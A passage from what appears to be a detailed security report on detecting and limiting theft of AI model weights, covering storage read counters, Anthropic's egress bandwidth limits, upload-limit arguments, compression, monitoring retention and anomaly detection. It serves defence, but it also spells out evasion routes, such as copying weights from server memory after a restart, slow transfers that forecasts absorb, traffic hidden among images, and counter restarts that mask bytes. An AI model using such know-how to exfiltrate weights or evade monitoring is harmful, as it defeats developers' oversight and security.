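With 500 loads, the ratio is about 0.04. The model's size doesn't affect it, because a larger model increases the data read by the theft and by ordinary loads in the same proportion.

The developer can remove most of the uncertainty by counting job starts. Suppose the scheduler recorded 487 starts on one day, and each one read a 1.05 TB model. Those starts account for 511.35 TB of reads. If the storage system counted 512.40 TB, the remaining 1.05 TB is exactly the size of one model.

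Loads that fail partway make this less tidy. Suppose that one load in 100 stops at a random point and the server tries again, while the scheduler records only the successful start. About five partial loads a day would then add unexplained reads, with a standard deviation of

√(5 × 1/3) × 1.05 TB ≈ 1.36 TB.

The 1/3 is the average square of a random fraction between 0 and 1. The ratio rises from 0.04 to about 0.8. If only one load in 1,000 failed, it would be about 2.4. So the comparison depends heavily on how well the developer records failed loads, which is routine bookkeeping not designed to detect theft.

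A thief can defeat a comparison of storage reads with recorded server starts by restarting a server and copying the weights from its memory. The reads then match a recorded start, so the investigator has to ask why that server restarted.

### Where the extra read becomes visible

How much a copy stands out depends heavily on where the developer counts reads and how many legitimate loads the counter includes. The table applies the formula above to invented but plausible cases, all with a 1.05 TB model.

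| Counter | Ordinary reads per day | Standard deviation | Ratio for one extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that 500 servers load daily from shared storage | 525 TB | 23.5 TB | 0.04 |
| Unreleased model that researchers load ten times a day | 10.5 TB | 3.3 TB | 0.3 |
| Popular model that servers load from local caches, with two new servers a day | 2.1 TB | 1.5 TB | 0.7 |
| Retired model that nobody loads | 0 | 0 | No ordinary reads to hide among |
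| Machine that never loads models | 0 | 0 | No ordinary reads to hide among |

The last two rows are the useful ones because nothing else adds to the counter, so any sizeable read stands out. Copying slowly would barely help a thief. Spreading 1.05 TB over 30 days would still add 35 GB a day to a total that should be zero. The developer would need only a rule that sends a message whenever the counter increases, with no statistical analysis.

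### Counting by volume

To get a row like the one for the retired model, the developer has to count that model's reads separately. Many storage systems can count reads for each volume, which is a part of the storage that servers treat as a separate disk or folder tree. A storage array (a cabinet of drives with its own controllers) typically keeps a total of the bytes read from each volume. If every model has its own volume, each volume's total is in effect its model's total.

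The total is useless again if the retired model shares a volume with popular models or with other data that servers read all the time. DeepSeek, for example, uses 3FS to store intermediate results from earlier prompts, so that its servers can reuse them when another request begins in the same way. Reads of these results peaked at 40 GiB per second, equivalent to reading a 1.05 TB model every 24 seconds.

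Backup software and programs that check files for damage read a model's weights even when the model is unused. A monthly backup would read all 1.05 TB once, the same amount as a theft. But these jobs run on a schedule, so the developer knows when to expect them. If a thief copied the model on the same night as the backup, the total read that night would be 2.10 TB instead of the expected 1.05 TB.

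An unreleased model falls in between. It is probably the developer's most valuable model, and researchers load it often to test it. At ten loads a day the ratio is only 0.3, but a person can check each of the ten entries against a named experiment, which would not be possible with 500.

### Counting by client

Read counts for each client show which machine read the weights, and this often matters more than the amount read. A 1 TB read from the model store by a laptop or login server is clearly odd, even without a baseline.

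A careful thief would choose a server that loads models anyway. That server would then read 2.10 TB that day, while most others read 1.05 TB. Suppose one in 20 of the developer's 500 servers crashes on an ordinary day and loads the model a second time. Those 25 servers would also read 2.10 TB, so the investigator could check 26 servers for the one that had not crashed.

Cloud companies already sell tools for monitoring storage traffic. Alibaba Cloud's dashboards show it for a whole cluster, for the busiest pods and for each pod separately. A pod is a group of programs that the cluster software starts and stops together. The list of busiest pods would be little help in finding a thief, because 500 pods that each load the model would show as much traffic as the thief's. The view of single pods is more useful, if somebody kept the figures after the pod disappeared.

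The number of connected clients can also be a clue. Ceph's *Metrics*, a reference page for another widely used file system, lists the current number of client sessions among the software's published measurements. If no clients are using a retired model's store, an unfamiliar machine that connects to it raises that number from zero to one, however slowly it reads. The number is a gauge, like free disk space, so a short connection could start and end between two readings and be missed.

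### Weights in local caches

Developers can avoid 525 TB of daily traffic by storing the weights on each server's own drives. Shared storage then delivers the weights only when a new version comes out or somebody adds a server. If two servers are added a day, staff can account for each load by hand.

But the weights can now be stolen from 500 more places. A thief who breaks into one server can copy them from its local drive without touching the shared storage, so the copying doesn't change any of the counters there.

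Some caching software keeps its own counts. GooseFS, for example, keeps copies of remote files close to the programs that use them. According to Tencent Cloud's documentation, one GooseFS measurement totals the bytes that programs read from the cache over a local connection, across all workers (the machines that hold the cached data). In a total covering 500 servers, one extra read would again be too small to notice. GooseFS also publishes measurements for each worker under its network address, which would help more. But a thief with root access might read the cached files directly from the disk, which the software would presumably not count.

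Reading 1.05 TB of weights adds about 2.05 million units to the drive's Data Units Read counter, divided among the server's drives if there are several. On a server that keeps the model in memory for weeks, those drives may otherwise read little data, and a rise of that size would be obvious to anyone who compared two readings of the counter. On a server that reloads the model every day, one copy would double the counter's usual increase for that day.

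## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

Hundreds of servers inside an AI developer's network may load the same weights every day, so one more load is easy to miss. Legitimate copies of the weights should rarely leave the network, though. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided to restrict and monitor outbound data from the systems that hold its weights, and it explained why in May 2025.

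### What Anthropic introduced in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections as models become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. A thief who had the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so ASL-3 covers theft as well as misuse.

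Anthropic's post *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Many are established practice elsewhere, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Anthropic considers one of them, "egress bandwidth controls," more specific to its situation. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are kept. Anthropic calls them preliminary and experimental in the full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

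Model weights are large, so Anthropic limits outbound traffic to make them slow to copy. Security systems can also block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. In 2025, the company expected to eventually lower the limits so far that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being caught. Anthropic published no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a copy would take.

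To introduce the controls, Anthropic had to find out which data were leaving its internal systems, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The same knowledge would help an investigator, since a rise in traffic is much easier to interpret when somebody has already listed the ordinary causes.

### The controls in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of the company's models, and security must now cover insider threats. The bandwidth controls have therefore probably stayed in place, but the policy doesn't guarantee it. The 2025 ASL-3 standard required strong protection against most attackers and listed expected measures such as encryption, physical security and access management, but not bandwidth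 limits. Anthropic could therefore have replaced those limits with something else and still met that standard.

Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same report, identifies offensive cyber capability as the biggest driver of the report's changes, including those in the appendix on weight security. This makes a limit on outbound bandwidth more relevant, because it is meant to work after an attacker has broken in.

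Anthropic's researchers have also kept working on the idea. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), which Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic wrote with Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, describes limiting outbound traffic as a promising defence and explores ways to make the limits stricter.

### The argument from size

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. They trace the defence of limiting outbound bandwidth to Anthropic's 2025 work, a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and a 2024 report from RAND, the American research organisation.

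*Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, covers more than limits on outbound bandwidth. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels and recommends preliminary benchmarks for reaching them. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

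Greenblatt worked out the size argument in more detail in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from an AI safety organisation. Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small files that can slip out among ordinary traffic. Weights are unusual because a model might write, over its whole commercial life, an amount of text not vastly larger than the model itself. His argument has three steps:

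1. Under a common rule for dividing a training budget, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. Customers probably won't have the developer's best model write more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it read in training, and may have it write far fewer. With more demand than that, the developer would do better to train a stronger model.
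3. The developer can compress the text before it leaves. Identical copies of a weaker model sit inside and outside the protected data centre, and only the information that the weaker model could not predict has to cross the boundary.

Greenblatt tested this on a hypothetical future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token takes 0.1 bits after compression, the books take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. The result depends almost entirely on the compression. The books take up 100 TB at 1 bit per token, as much as the weights, and 3,200 TB uncompressed at about 4 bytes per token, enough to hide 32 copies. In a small experiment, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures.

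He gave the proposal a 25 per cent chance of cheaply preventing any theft that did not involve breaching physical security, and a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence even if it could not guarantee this. He said that he was not a security expert and that his main uncertainty, the ratio between output and model size, depended on information only AI companies had.

### A copy against one day of text

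The ratio has become less favourable as people use the models more. Suppose a developer's models write one trillion tokens a day for customers, at about 4 bytes each:

1 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB.

A 1.05 TB copy, roughly the size of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, adds 26 per cent to the volume of text sent that day. If the daily total ordinarily varies by 5 per cent, or 0.2 TB, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 5, and the copy stands out. If the thief sends it all within an hour, traffic in that hour would rise to more than seven times its usual level, since an average hour carries 167 GB of text.

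One trillion tokens is a reasonable assumption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2024 that ChatGPT generated 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a post accompanying their 2025 paper, that production servers generate about 1 TB of tokens a day. At that volume, copying the weights would roughly double the day's traffic.

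The same post, which Warr co-wrote, contains the most important criticism of bandwidth limits. A developer can set a low cap on staff logins and on the transfer of system logs, but a low cap on customers' answers would break its service. If a model takes up 1,000 GB and the limit is 800 GB a day, the limit delays a thief by only a day and a quarter.

### Images, voice and research data

Text is the most favourable case for the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes customers who each receive ten pages of text a day, then adds an image, half an hour of speech and, in a hypothetical future, live video. About 150 million such customers would receive one trillion tokens of text a day. The table assumes 1 MB per image, speech at 32 kilobits per second, half an hour of video at 2 megabits per second, and a daily total that varies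 by 5 per cent.

| What customers receive | Traffic per day | Share added by a 1.05 TB copy | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 TB | 26% | 5.3 |
| Text and images | 154 TB | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| Text, images and speech | 1,234 TB | 0.09% | 0.02 |
| Text, images, speech and video | 68,734 TB | 0.002% | 0.0003 |

One image a day per customer is enough traffic to hide the copying of the weights. A developer that sends images and text through the same exit therefore can't rely on total outbound traffic to detect it.

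Staff traffic can have the same effect, even when the average is modest. If researchers send a 20 TB dataset to another cloud company on two random days a week, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 9 TB, and the ratio for one copy falls from 5.3 to 0.12. Customers who download large generated files or their own stored data in bulk would add similar spikes.

The developer can recover much of the lost signal by counting these flows separately. Anthropic's limits apply to the environments that hold the weights, not to the company's whole internet connection, which should keep many research downloads and office traffic out of the total. Billing records can also help. If the developer knows how many tokens it charged for and can predict their size in bytes to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty in a 4 TB day is 0.04 TB. A copy sent outside the billed answers would be 26 times that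 size. Like matching storage reads to recorded server starts, this comparison fails if the records are incomplete.

### Why a limit differs from a capacity graph

Jisc's traffic record seems to have prompted no warning on the night of the British Library theft. A bandwidth limit has an owner, a maximum traffic level, and an alarm or a block when traffic exceeds it. Someone has to decide in advance how much data should leave in order to set that maximum, whereas an engineer reading a capacity graph usually wants to know whether the link is nearly full.

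To choose the number, the owner needs to know how long a copy would take under it. If S is the size of the copy, L the daily limit and U the ordinary daily traffic, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs

T = S / (L − U) days.

If ordinary traffic is 4 TB a day and the limit is 5 TB, a 1.05 TB copy takes just over a day. Lowering the limit to 4.1 TB makes the copy take ten and a half days, but any busy day would interrupt the service. An exit used only by administrators is much easier to protect. If they normally send 10 GB a day and the limit is 45 GB, the copy takes 30 days.

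An alarm partway through a theft also helps more with model weights than it did at the British Library, where every stolen document was useful by itself. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than all of it. If an alarm sounded when hourly text traffic reached twice its usual 167 GB, a thief trying to send the whole copy within that hour would have sent about 16 per cent of it. Blocking the traffic then would save most of the model's value. Somebody has to respond to the alarm, or the developer has to let software block traffic automatically and accept that it will sometimes cut off customers.

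Intruders and staff also have reasons to get around a bandwidth limit that don't apply to a capacity graph. Intruders may not know about a monitoring database, but Anthropic has announced its controls, and staff whose work the controls interrupt will ask for exceptions. In its 2025 report, the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps for its security controls in general. The argument from size doesn't hold for any route exempted from the bandwidth limit.

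Greenblatt suggested enforcing limits in equipment that an intruder can't reprogram. The outbound cable would be physically unable to carry much data, and several independent devices would count the bytes on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, develops the same approach. It calls for hardware that caps outbound traffic, so that the weights cannot leave within a useful time even if nobody detects the attempt. According to the draft, this works only if the model is substantially larger than the output that needs to cross the boundary, and otherwise the developer needs a different control.

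Such equipment would also make the byte count more useful to a later investigator, because a reading from a device that an intruder could not alter sets an upper bound on how much was stolen. If the outbound total for a month were 300 GB, nobody could have taken a full 1.05 TB copy through that exit that month, whatever the logs on other machines showed.

### Compressed weights

A thief may not need to send 1.05 TB. Brown and colleagues found that it may be possible to compress weights by a factor of 16 or more, although they tested this mainly on small open models.

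The developer can respond by setting its alarms to detect the smallest useful copy, 0.1 or 0.2 TB instead of 1 TB. If it sends 4 TB of text a day and that varies by 5 per cent, a 0.2 TB copy is only as large as the normal variation, so the developer would also have to reduce ordinary traffic. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because text is generally easier to compress than weights. Using a shared smaller model, with add-ons trained on particular subjects, they losslessly compressed chat text to about a tenth of the size it takes up as token numbers. For one trillion tokens a day, this would cut traffic 19-fold, from 4 TB to about 0.21 TB, slightly more than the thief's 16-fold reduction.

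That comparison is rough because neither figure comes from a system in commercial use. An identical smaller model outside the protected environment has to decompress the text, and small numerical differences between machines can make decompression fail. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues worked only on text, and images, speech and video may not shrink nearly as much.

### Copies made gradually

A low limit may simply make a thief patient, and a slow copy is hard to see in daily totals.

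Greenblatt's original proposal covers this to some extent, because it limits the total that leaves over the model's life as well as the speed. A patient thief would still use up that total. The thief also has to stay hidden for longer. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of discovery each day, so that the chance of finishing a copy that takes T days is

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 per cent, a ten-day copy succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a 200-day copy about 13 per cent. These figures assume that p stays fixed, which is a simplification. An intruder who has gone unnoticed for six months may have become harder to find, and the real odds of success would then be higher than the formula gives.

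Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues add that a copy completed after months or years may have lost its value because newer models have overtaken it. The developer can't cap the traffic that carries answers to customers, so Rinberg and colleagues propose regenerating a sample of the answers on a separate server and checking that they match the originals. Under their assumptions, this would limit a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of that traffic and lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days.

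The strength of this reply depends on why the thief wants the model. A rival company gains little from year-old weights. But Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because of the danger that a model could help with weapons, and a model that can do so keeps that ability when a better one appears.

### Copies that leave on physical media

A byte limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Greenblatt accepts this but argues that forcing thieves to steal weights in person would still be a major improvement, because they could no longer work entirely from another country. He suggests a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. Anthropic's 2025 measures include layered office security, secure destruction of storage media and the second approval for access to weights.

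However, the machines may belong to somebody else. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a November 2025 LessWrong post, argues that the weights can be only as safe as the cloud companies with physical access to the machines keep them. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, dealt with the concern. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partner companies to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. The 2026 policy covers insiders more broadly, which may narrow the gap further, but bandwidth figures can't show whether it has.

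Strict limits can increase the use of physical media. The draft level 5 standard, as described in *Security Architecture*, requires transfers between protected sites that exceed the bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Every legitimate move of a large model would then create a portable copy. To track these copies, as the byte counter tracks data leaving over the network, the developer would need an inventory of drives with the dates each left and arrived.

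Some valuable information is too small for any of these measures to catch. A few pages describing a better training method would add only kilobytes to a link that carries terabytes. RAND also notes in a later report that the ideas behind a model's training can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

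## How long Prometheus and RRDtool keep a usable trace

Byte counts from a network exit, switch or storage server help a later investigator only if a database still holds them. The free program Prometheus keeps every reading until it reaches a certain age and then deletes it, so the trace of a theft disappears all at once. RRDtool, also free, gradually replaces old readings with averages, which makes the trace less detailed over time.

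### Prometheus and its 15-day limit

Prometheus reads counters from each machine at regular intervals and saves the running totals. It calculates rates only when someone queries them.

According to the *Storage* page of its documentation, Prometheus groups readings into two-hour blocks and later merges these into longer blocks, which can cover up to a tenth of the retention period. Prometheus deletes a block only once every reading in it has expired. With a 15-day limit, a merged block can span a day and a half, so some readings last more than 16 days.

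Prometheus keeps data for 15 days unless an administrator changes the limit, and its list of server settings still gave that default in July 2026. Products that include Prometheus may set a different default. Virtuozzo's *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics* gives seven days and warns that this may be too short even for troubleshooting. An investigator should check the server itself, because manuals can be wrong. Red Hat's bug report *OCP, default retention time for in-cluster prometheus is 15d, not 11d* concerns a manual that understated the period by four days.

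An administrator can also limit the size of the database, and then whichever limit is reached first applies. *Prometheus 3.11.0 is available* (roidelapluie, 2026) announced a setting that caps the database at a percentage of the disk. Under a size limit, collecting more data each day shortens the retention period. A 100 GB database holds 20 days of readings at 5 GB a day, but 10 days at 10 GB a day.

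Disk space is a poor reason to keep so little. Prometheus needs only one or two bytes per reading, and its developers give a formula for the total:

disk space = retention time × readings per second × bytes per reading.

A cluster of DeepSeek's size would produce 3,750 readings per second if it recorded one reading a minute for each pair of storage server and client. At two bytes each, a year of these readings would take up about 237 GB, less than a quarter of the size of one copy of a trillion-parameter model. A year of readings taken every five minutes on a single port would take up about 210 kB.

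The short default probably reflects how the developers expected people to use the software. The *storage.md* from an older version of Prometheus describes the local database as an "ephemeral sliding window of recent data". The current documentation says that the database can hold years of data with the right design. Prometheus can also send readings to a separate long-term store, so the local server may not hold the only copy.

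### RRDtool and its fixed-size file

RRDtool calculates the rate when a reading arrives and saves it instead of the running total. The *rrdcreate* manual page explains that RRDtool creates each file at its final size. The file contains several archives, each with a fixed number of rows. When an archive is full, the next value overwrites the oldest one.

An example in the RRDtool manual records electrical power once a second. The file keeps the one-second values for ten days, one-minute averages for 90 days, hourly averages for about 18 months and daily averages for ten years. That is just over a million values, or about 8 MB at eight bytes each. The same arrangement could record traffic on a network port, although most monitoring servers would start from five-minute readings.

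An archive can save the smallest, largest or last value in each period instead of the average. The administrator makes this choice when creating the file, usually long before anybody suspects a theft.

### The British Library theft after averaging

If the 440 GB stolen from the British Library left in one hour, the hourly average was about 978 megabits per second. The same transfer averages 40.7 megabits per second over a day and 5.8 over a week. Multiplying either average by its period still gives the 440 GB total, but the peak rate and the time of day can't be recovered.

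Whether anyone would notice depends on the ordinary variation. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 5 GB for a quiet night hour and 200 GB for a whole day, which includes the busy working hours. If the days vary independently, the standard deviation for a week is √7 × 200 GB, or about 530 GB.

| Period of each average | Rate that the theft adds | Ordinary variation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
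|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 978 Mb/s | 5 GB | 88 |
| One day | 41 Mb/s | 200 GB | 2.2 |
| One week | 5.8 Mb/s | 530 GB | 0.8 |

The theft is obvious in the hourly archive, looks like a busy day in the daily archive, and is smaller than the normal variation in the weekly archive. If the transfer began at half past one, it would be split between two hourly rows of 220 GB, each still with a ratio of 44.

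On this link, the same calculation for a 235 GB compressed version of a trillion-parameter model would give a ratio of 47 in hourly data and 1.2 in daily data.

An archive that saved each day's highest five-minute rate would show 978 megabits per second for the day of the theft. An investigator who also had the daily average could divide the extra 440 GB by that rate and conclude that the transfer lasted at least an hour. This works only if the transfer was faster than the day's ordinary peak.

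An archive of minimum values can reveal a slow theft. Sending 1.05 TB at a steady rate over 30 days takes 3.2 megabits per second. Daytime traffic hides a transfer that small, but the transfer raises the lowest reading of every night. On a link that normally carries almost no traffic at night, the daily minimum would jump and stay up for a month.

### Comparing a reading with its forecast

An investigator with no starting date needs software that flags unusual readings. The simplest method forecasts each reading from earlier ones and calculates the residual, which is the actual value minus the forecast.

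RRDtool includes the Holt-Winters forecasting method, which adds together a current level, a trend and a seasonal value for the time of day. With five-minute readings and a daily cycle, the file holds a seasonal value and a usual deviation for each of the day's 288 readings. An extra 20 GB can therefore count as abnormal at three in the morning but not at noon.

By default, RRDtool reports a failure when at least seven of the last nine readings fall outside the expected range. A one-hour theft of 440 GB covers 12 five-minute readings, so the report would come after about 35 minutes, when some 257 GB had left. On a port ten times as fast, the same theft would take six minutes and affect at most three readings. A full 1.05 TB copy would take 14 minutes and affect about four, so the default rule would miss both. An administrator can lower the number of readings required, but this would cause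 more false alarms.

A patient thief has a different advantage. The forecast adapts to recent readings, so it gradually absorbs a steady increase in traffic.

### Searching many ports at once

A theft usually raises several counters together, so a method that looks at all of them may find a copy too small to notice on any one port. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) presents such a method for the kind of byte counts that SNMP provides, and many later papers build on it.

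They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of measurements. Traffic on most links rises in the day and falls at night, so a few patterns can describe nearly all of it. On two networks with more than 40 links each, three or four patterns accounted for the vast majority of the variation. The method has four steps:

1. Put the readings in a table with one row for each ten-minute period and one column for each link, and subtract each link's average.
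2. Find the main patterns and treat the first few as normal. Lakhina and colleagues ended up with four.
3. Split each row of readings, y, into a part that the normal patterns explain and a residual: y = ŷ + ỹ.
4. Add up the squares of the residuals across all links, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The software then tests every possible route through the network to find the one that best explains the residual, and estimates how many extra bytes travelled along it. This would give the investigator the entry point, exit point and estimated size of a theft.

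Lakhina and colleagues tried this on two weeks of data from the European network of Sprint, an American telecoms company, and one week from Abilene, an American research network. To get a list of real anomalies for comparison, they modelled the regular cycles in each route's traffic separately.

| Data | Large anomalies found | False alarms | Found anomalies traced to the right route | Average error in size |
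|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, July | 9 of 9 | 1 in 999 periods | 9 of 9 | 15.6% |
| Sprint, August | 7 of 11 | 0 in 997 | 6 of 7 | 21.0% |
| Abilene, April | 5 of 6 | 10 in 1,002 | 3 of 5 | 33.0% |

A person could check eleven false alarms in three weeks. But a statistical method produced the list of "real" anomalies, and Lakhina and colleagues say that some of them were mistakes. When another method produced the list, the search found nine of 12 anomalies and raised 23 false alarms. The paper doesn't show that anyone had stolen anything, so the results measure how well the search finds sudden changes in traffic. The link totals also came from sampled traffic records, not SNMP, though the two agreed to within 5 per cent on most links.

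The other method shows a trap for anyone who forecasts from recent readings. It predicts the next value as a weighted average of the latest value and the previous forecast. Suppose that the forecast is 10 GB an hour, the theft raises one hour to 450 GB, and the latest value has a weight of 0.25. The next forecast is

0.25 × 450 + 0.75 × 10 = 120 GB.

Traffic then returns to 10 GB, and the software falsely reports a second anomaly of 110 GB. Lakhina and colleagues avoided this by forecasting both forwards and backwards in time and taking the smaller difference. An investigator can do the same with stored readings, but the method doesn't work for a live alarm.

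They also worked out how large an anomaly must be for the method to be certain to catch it. In slightly simplified notation, the number of extra bytes b must satisfy

b > 2δ / (s√k).

Here δ is the square root of the alarm threshold, k is the number of links that the extra traffic crosses, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how little the route resembles the normal patterns. If s is the same, a copy that crosses four links needs half as many bytes to trigger the alarm as one that crosses a single link. Routes with large and variable traffic tend to have a low s. At an AI developer, the route from the weight store to servers that load models all day would probably be one of these, so a copy along it would be among the hardest to find.

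### Later work on the method

Ringberg, Soule and colleagues made the most damaging criticisms in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007). Christophe Diot co-wrote both this paper and the original, and Lakhina's team supplied the code. Ringberg and colleagues tested it on a week of data from Abilene and from Europe's GÉANT. Slightly changing how many patterns counted as normal could change the false alarm rate by a factor of three or more, and the best setting differed between the two networks. Adding too much traffic together hid all but the most obvious anomalies.

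Ringberg and colleagues also found that a very large anomaly can become part of the "normal" patterns. A short but drastic event on GÉANT went largely undetected for this reason. The British Library's transfer could similarly distort a model built from the week it happened, so it would be better to build the model from earlier weeks. They measured the variety of network addresses and port numbers in the traffic rather than bytes, so their false alarm rates may not carry over to byte counters. The distortion should, because it comes from how PCA chooses its patterns.

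PCA also needs at least as many readings in time as there are counters. In its default retention period of 15 days, Prometheus collects 4,320 five-minute readings per counter, which is enough for a few thousand ports. A cluster of DeepSeek's size has 225,000 pairs of machines, so each pair would need 225,000 readings, which would take 156 days at one a minute. With the default retention, Prometheus would delete the first readings months before there were enough to analyze.

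Researchers have since repaired some of these faults. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2009) found that much of the instability arises because ordinary PCA ignores how each reading depends on earlier ones, and that accounting for this improved results significantly. It also applied PCA to several measurements from one router, which would suit a developer whose weights can leave through only one exit. *Network Volume Anomaly Detection and Identification in Large-scale Networks* (2016) describes a method that updates its model as new SNMP readings arrive. *Study of Anomaly Detection Based on Randomized Subspace Methods in IP Networks* (2017) reports better results than PCA from methods that also avoid PCA's most compute-intensive calculation. *MSNM-Sensor* (2019) argues for keeping PCA because an analyst can trace an alarm back to the measurements that caused it, which is hard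 with most machine learning. Being able to trace an alarm matters if the result might be used in court.

*Demystifying the Performance of Data Transfers in High-Performance Research Networks* (Saeedizade, Zhang and Arslan, 2023) describes a system that collects better data, measuring each file transfer once a second, and diagnoses why transfers are slow. The researchers deliberately caused eight kinds of fault on eight test networks. Machine learning models did well on networks they had trained on but poorly on new ones. A set of hand-written rules scored 87 to 98 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Without changes, the system would be poor at detecting theft, because it follows only transfers between addresses on an approved list, and a thief's server would not be on it.

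### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies call the number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery "dwell time". Google's security business Mandiant publishes the best-known figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days.

The overall median is probably too low for stolen weights because it includes attacks by ransomware gangs, which have to announce themselves to get paid. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Someone who steals a model to run it has no reason to contact the victim. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet.

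In a discussion of espionage groups, Kutscher describes intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an intruder hidden access to network equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways. These were the longest intrusions in the report, lasting an average of 393 days before discovery. Mandiant notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is often gone by the time of discovery.

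The next table shows what trace of the one-hour theft would remain after each of these periods. The "small RRDtool file" is a hypothetical file that keeps five-minute readings for two days, hourly averages for 60 days and daily averages for two years. The "large RRDtool file" follows the manual's example.

| Database | After 14 days | After 122 days | After 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, seven-day limit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
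| Prometheus, 15-day limit | Every reading | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small RRDtool file | Hourly averages (ratio 88) | Daily averages (ratio 2.2) | Daily averages (ratio 2.2) |
| Large RRDtool file | One-minute averages | Hourly averages (ratio 88) | Hourly averages (ratio 88) |

Jisc's Netsight stores data for up to three years, so it would also cover all three periods, though any averaging would affect how clearly the theft showed.

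The table assumes the worst case, in which the thief copies the files on the day of arrival, but many thieves wait. The intruder at InfoTrax first got in 672 days before a full disk revealed the theft, but queried the records of a million people only five days before. A database that kept 15 days of readings would have covered the week of that query but none of the 17 earlier intrusions.

### Missed readings and restarts

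Prometheus saves running totals, so if it misses an hour of readings during a theft, it loses only the timing, unless the device also restarted. RRDtool can lose all record of the theft. Each file has a "heartbeat", the longest acceptable time between readings. If the heartbeat is ten minutes and the server misses an hour, RRDtool marks the whole period as unknown and discards the 440 GB. It then calculates the daily average from the other 23 hours. In the manual's example, an average counts as valid if no more than half of its readings are unknown, so the day would look complete and ordinary. But with a very long heartbeat, such as one day, a single reading can fill the whole day with one flat rate.

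Some scripts save a zero when they miss a reading. According to *rrd beginners*, RRDtool then calculates the next difference from that zero. For a port whose total is 8,437.5 GB, that would produce a false five-minute spike of 225 gigabits per second. RRDtool rejects such a value if the administrator has entered the port's real maximum speed.

When a device restarts, its counter returns to zero, which is hard to distinguish from a 32-bit counter wrapping. In RRDtool's manual, Don Baarda estimates that on a 100-megabit port with five-minute readings, the software would treat a restart as a wrap about 80 per cent of the time. This error adds at most 4.3 GB, too little to look like the theft of a large model. With 64-bit counters it would add 18 billion GB, which any sensible limit on maximum speed would rule out.

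Prometheus treats every fall in a counter as a restart and assumes that counting resumed from zero. With five-minute readings, a restart on a gigabit port can hide at most 37.5 GB of traffic from either program, less than a tenth of the British Library's transfer. On a 100-gigabit port it can hide up to 3.75 TB, enough for three copies of a trillion-parameter model. An unexplained restart of a fast switch therefore deserves the same attention as an unexplained spike in traffic.

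Gaps also have innocent causes. Prometheus 3.14.0 fixed two faults that could lose stored data, one of them silently. A graph can show gaps even when no data is missing. By default, Prometheus looks back only five minutes for the latest value, so a counter that it reads every ten minutes appears as a broken line.

### Clocks

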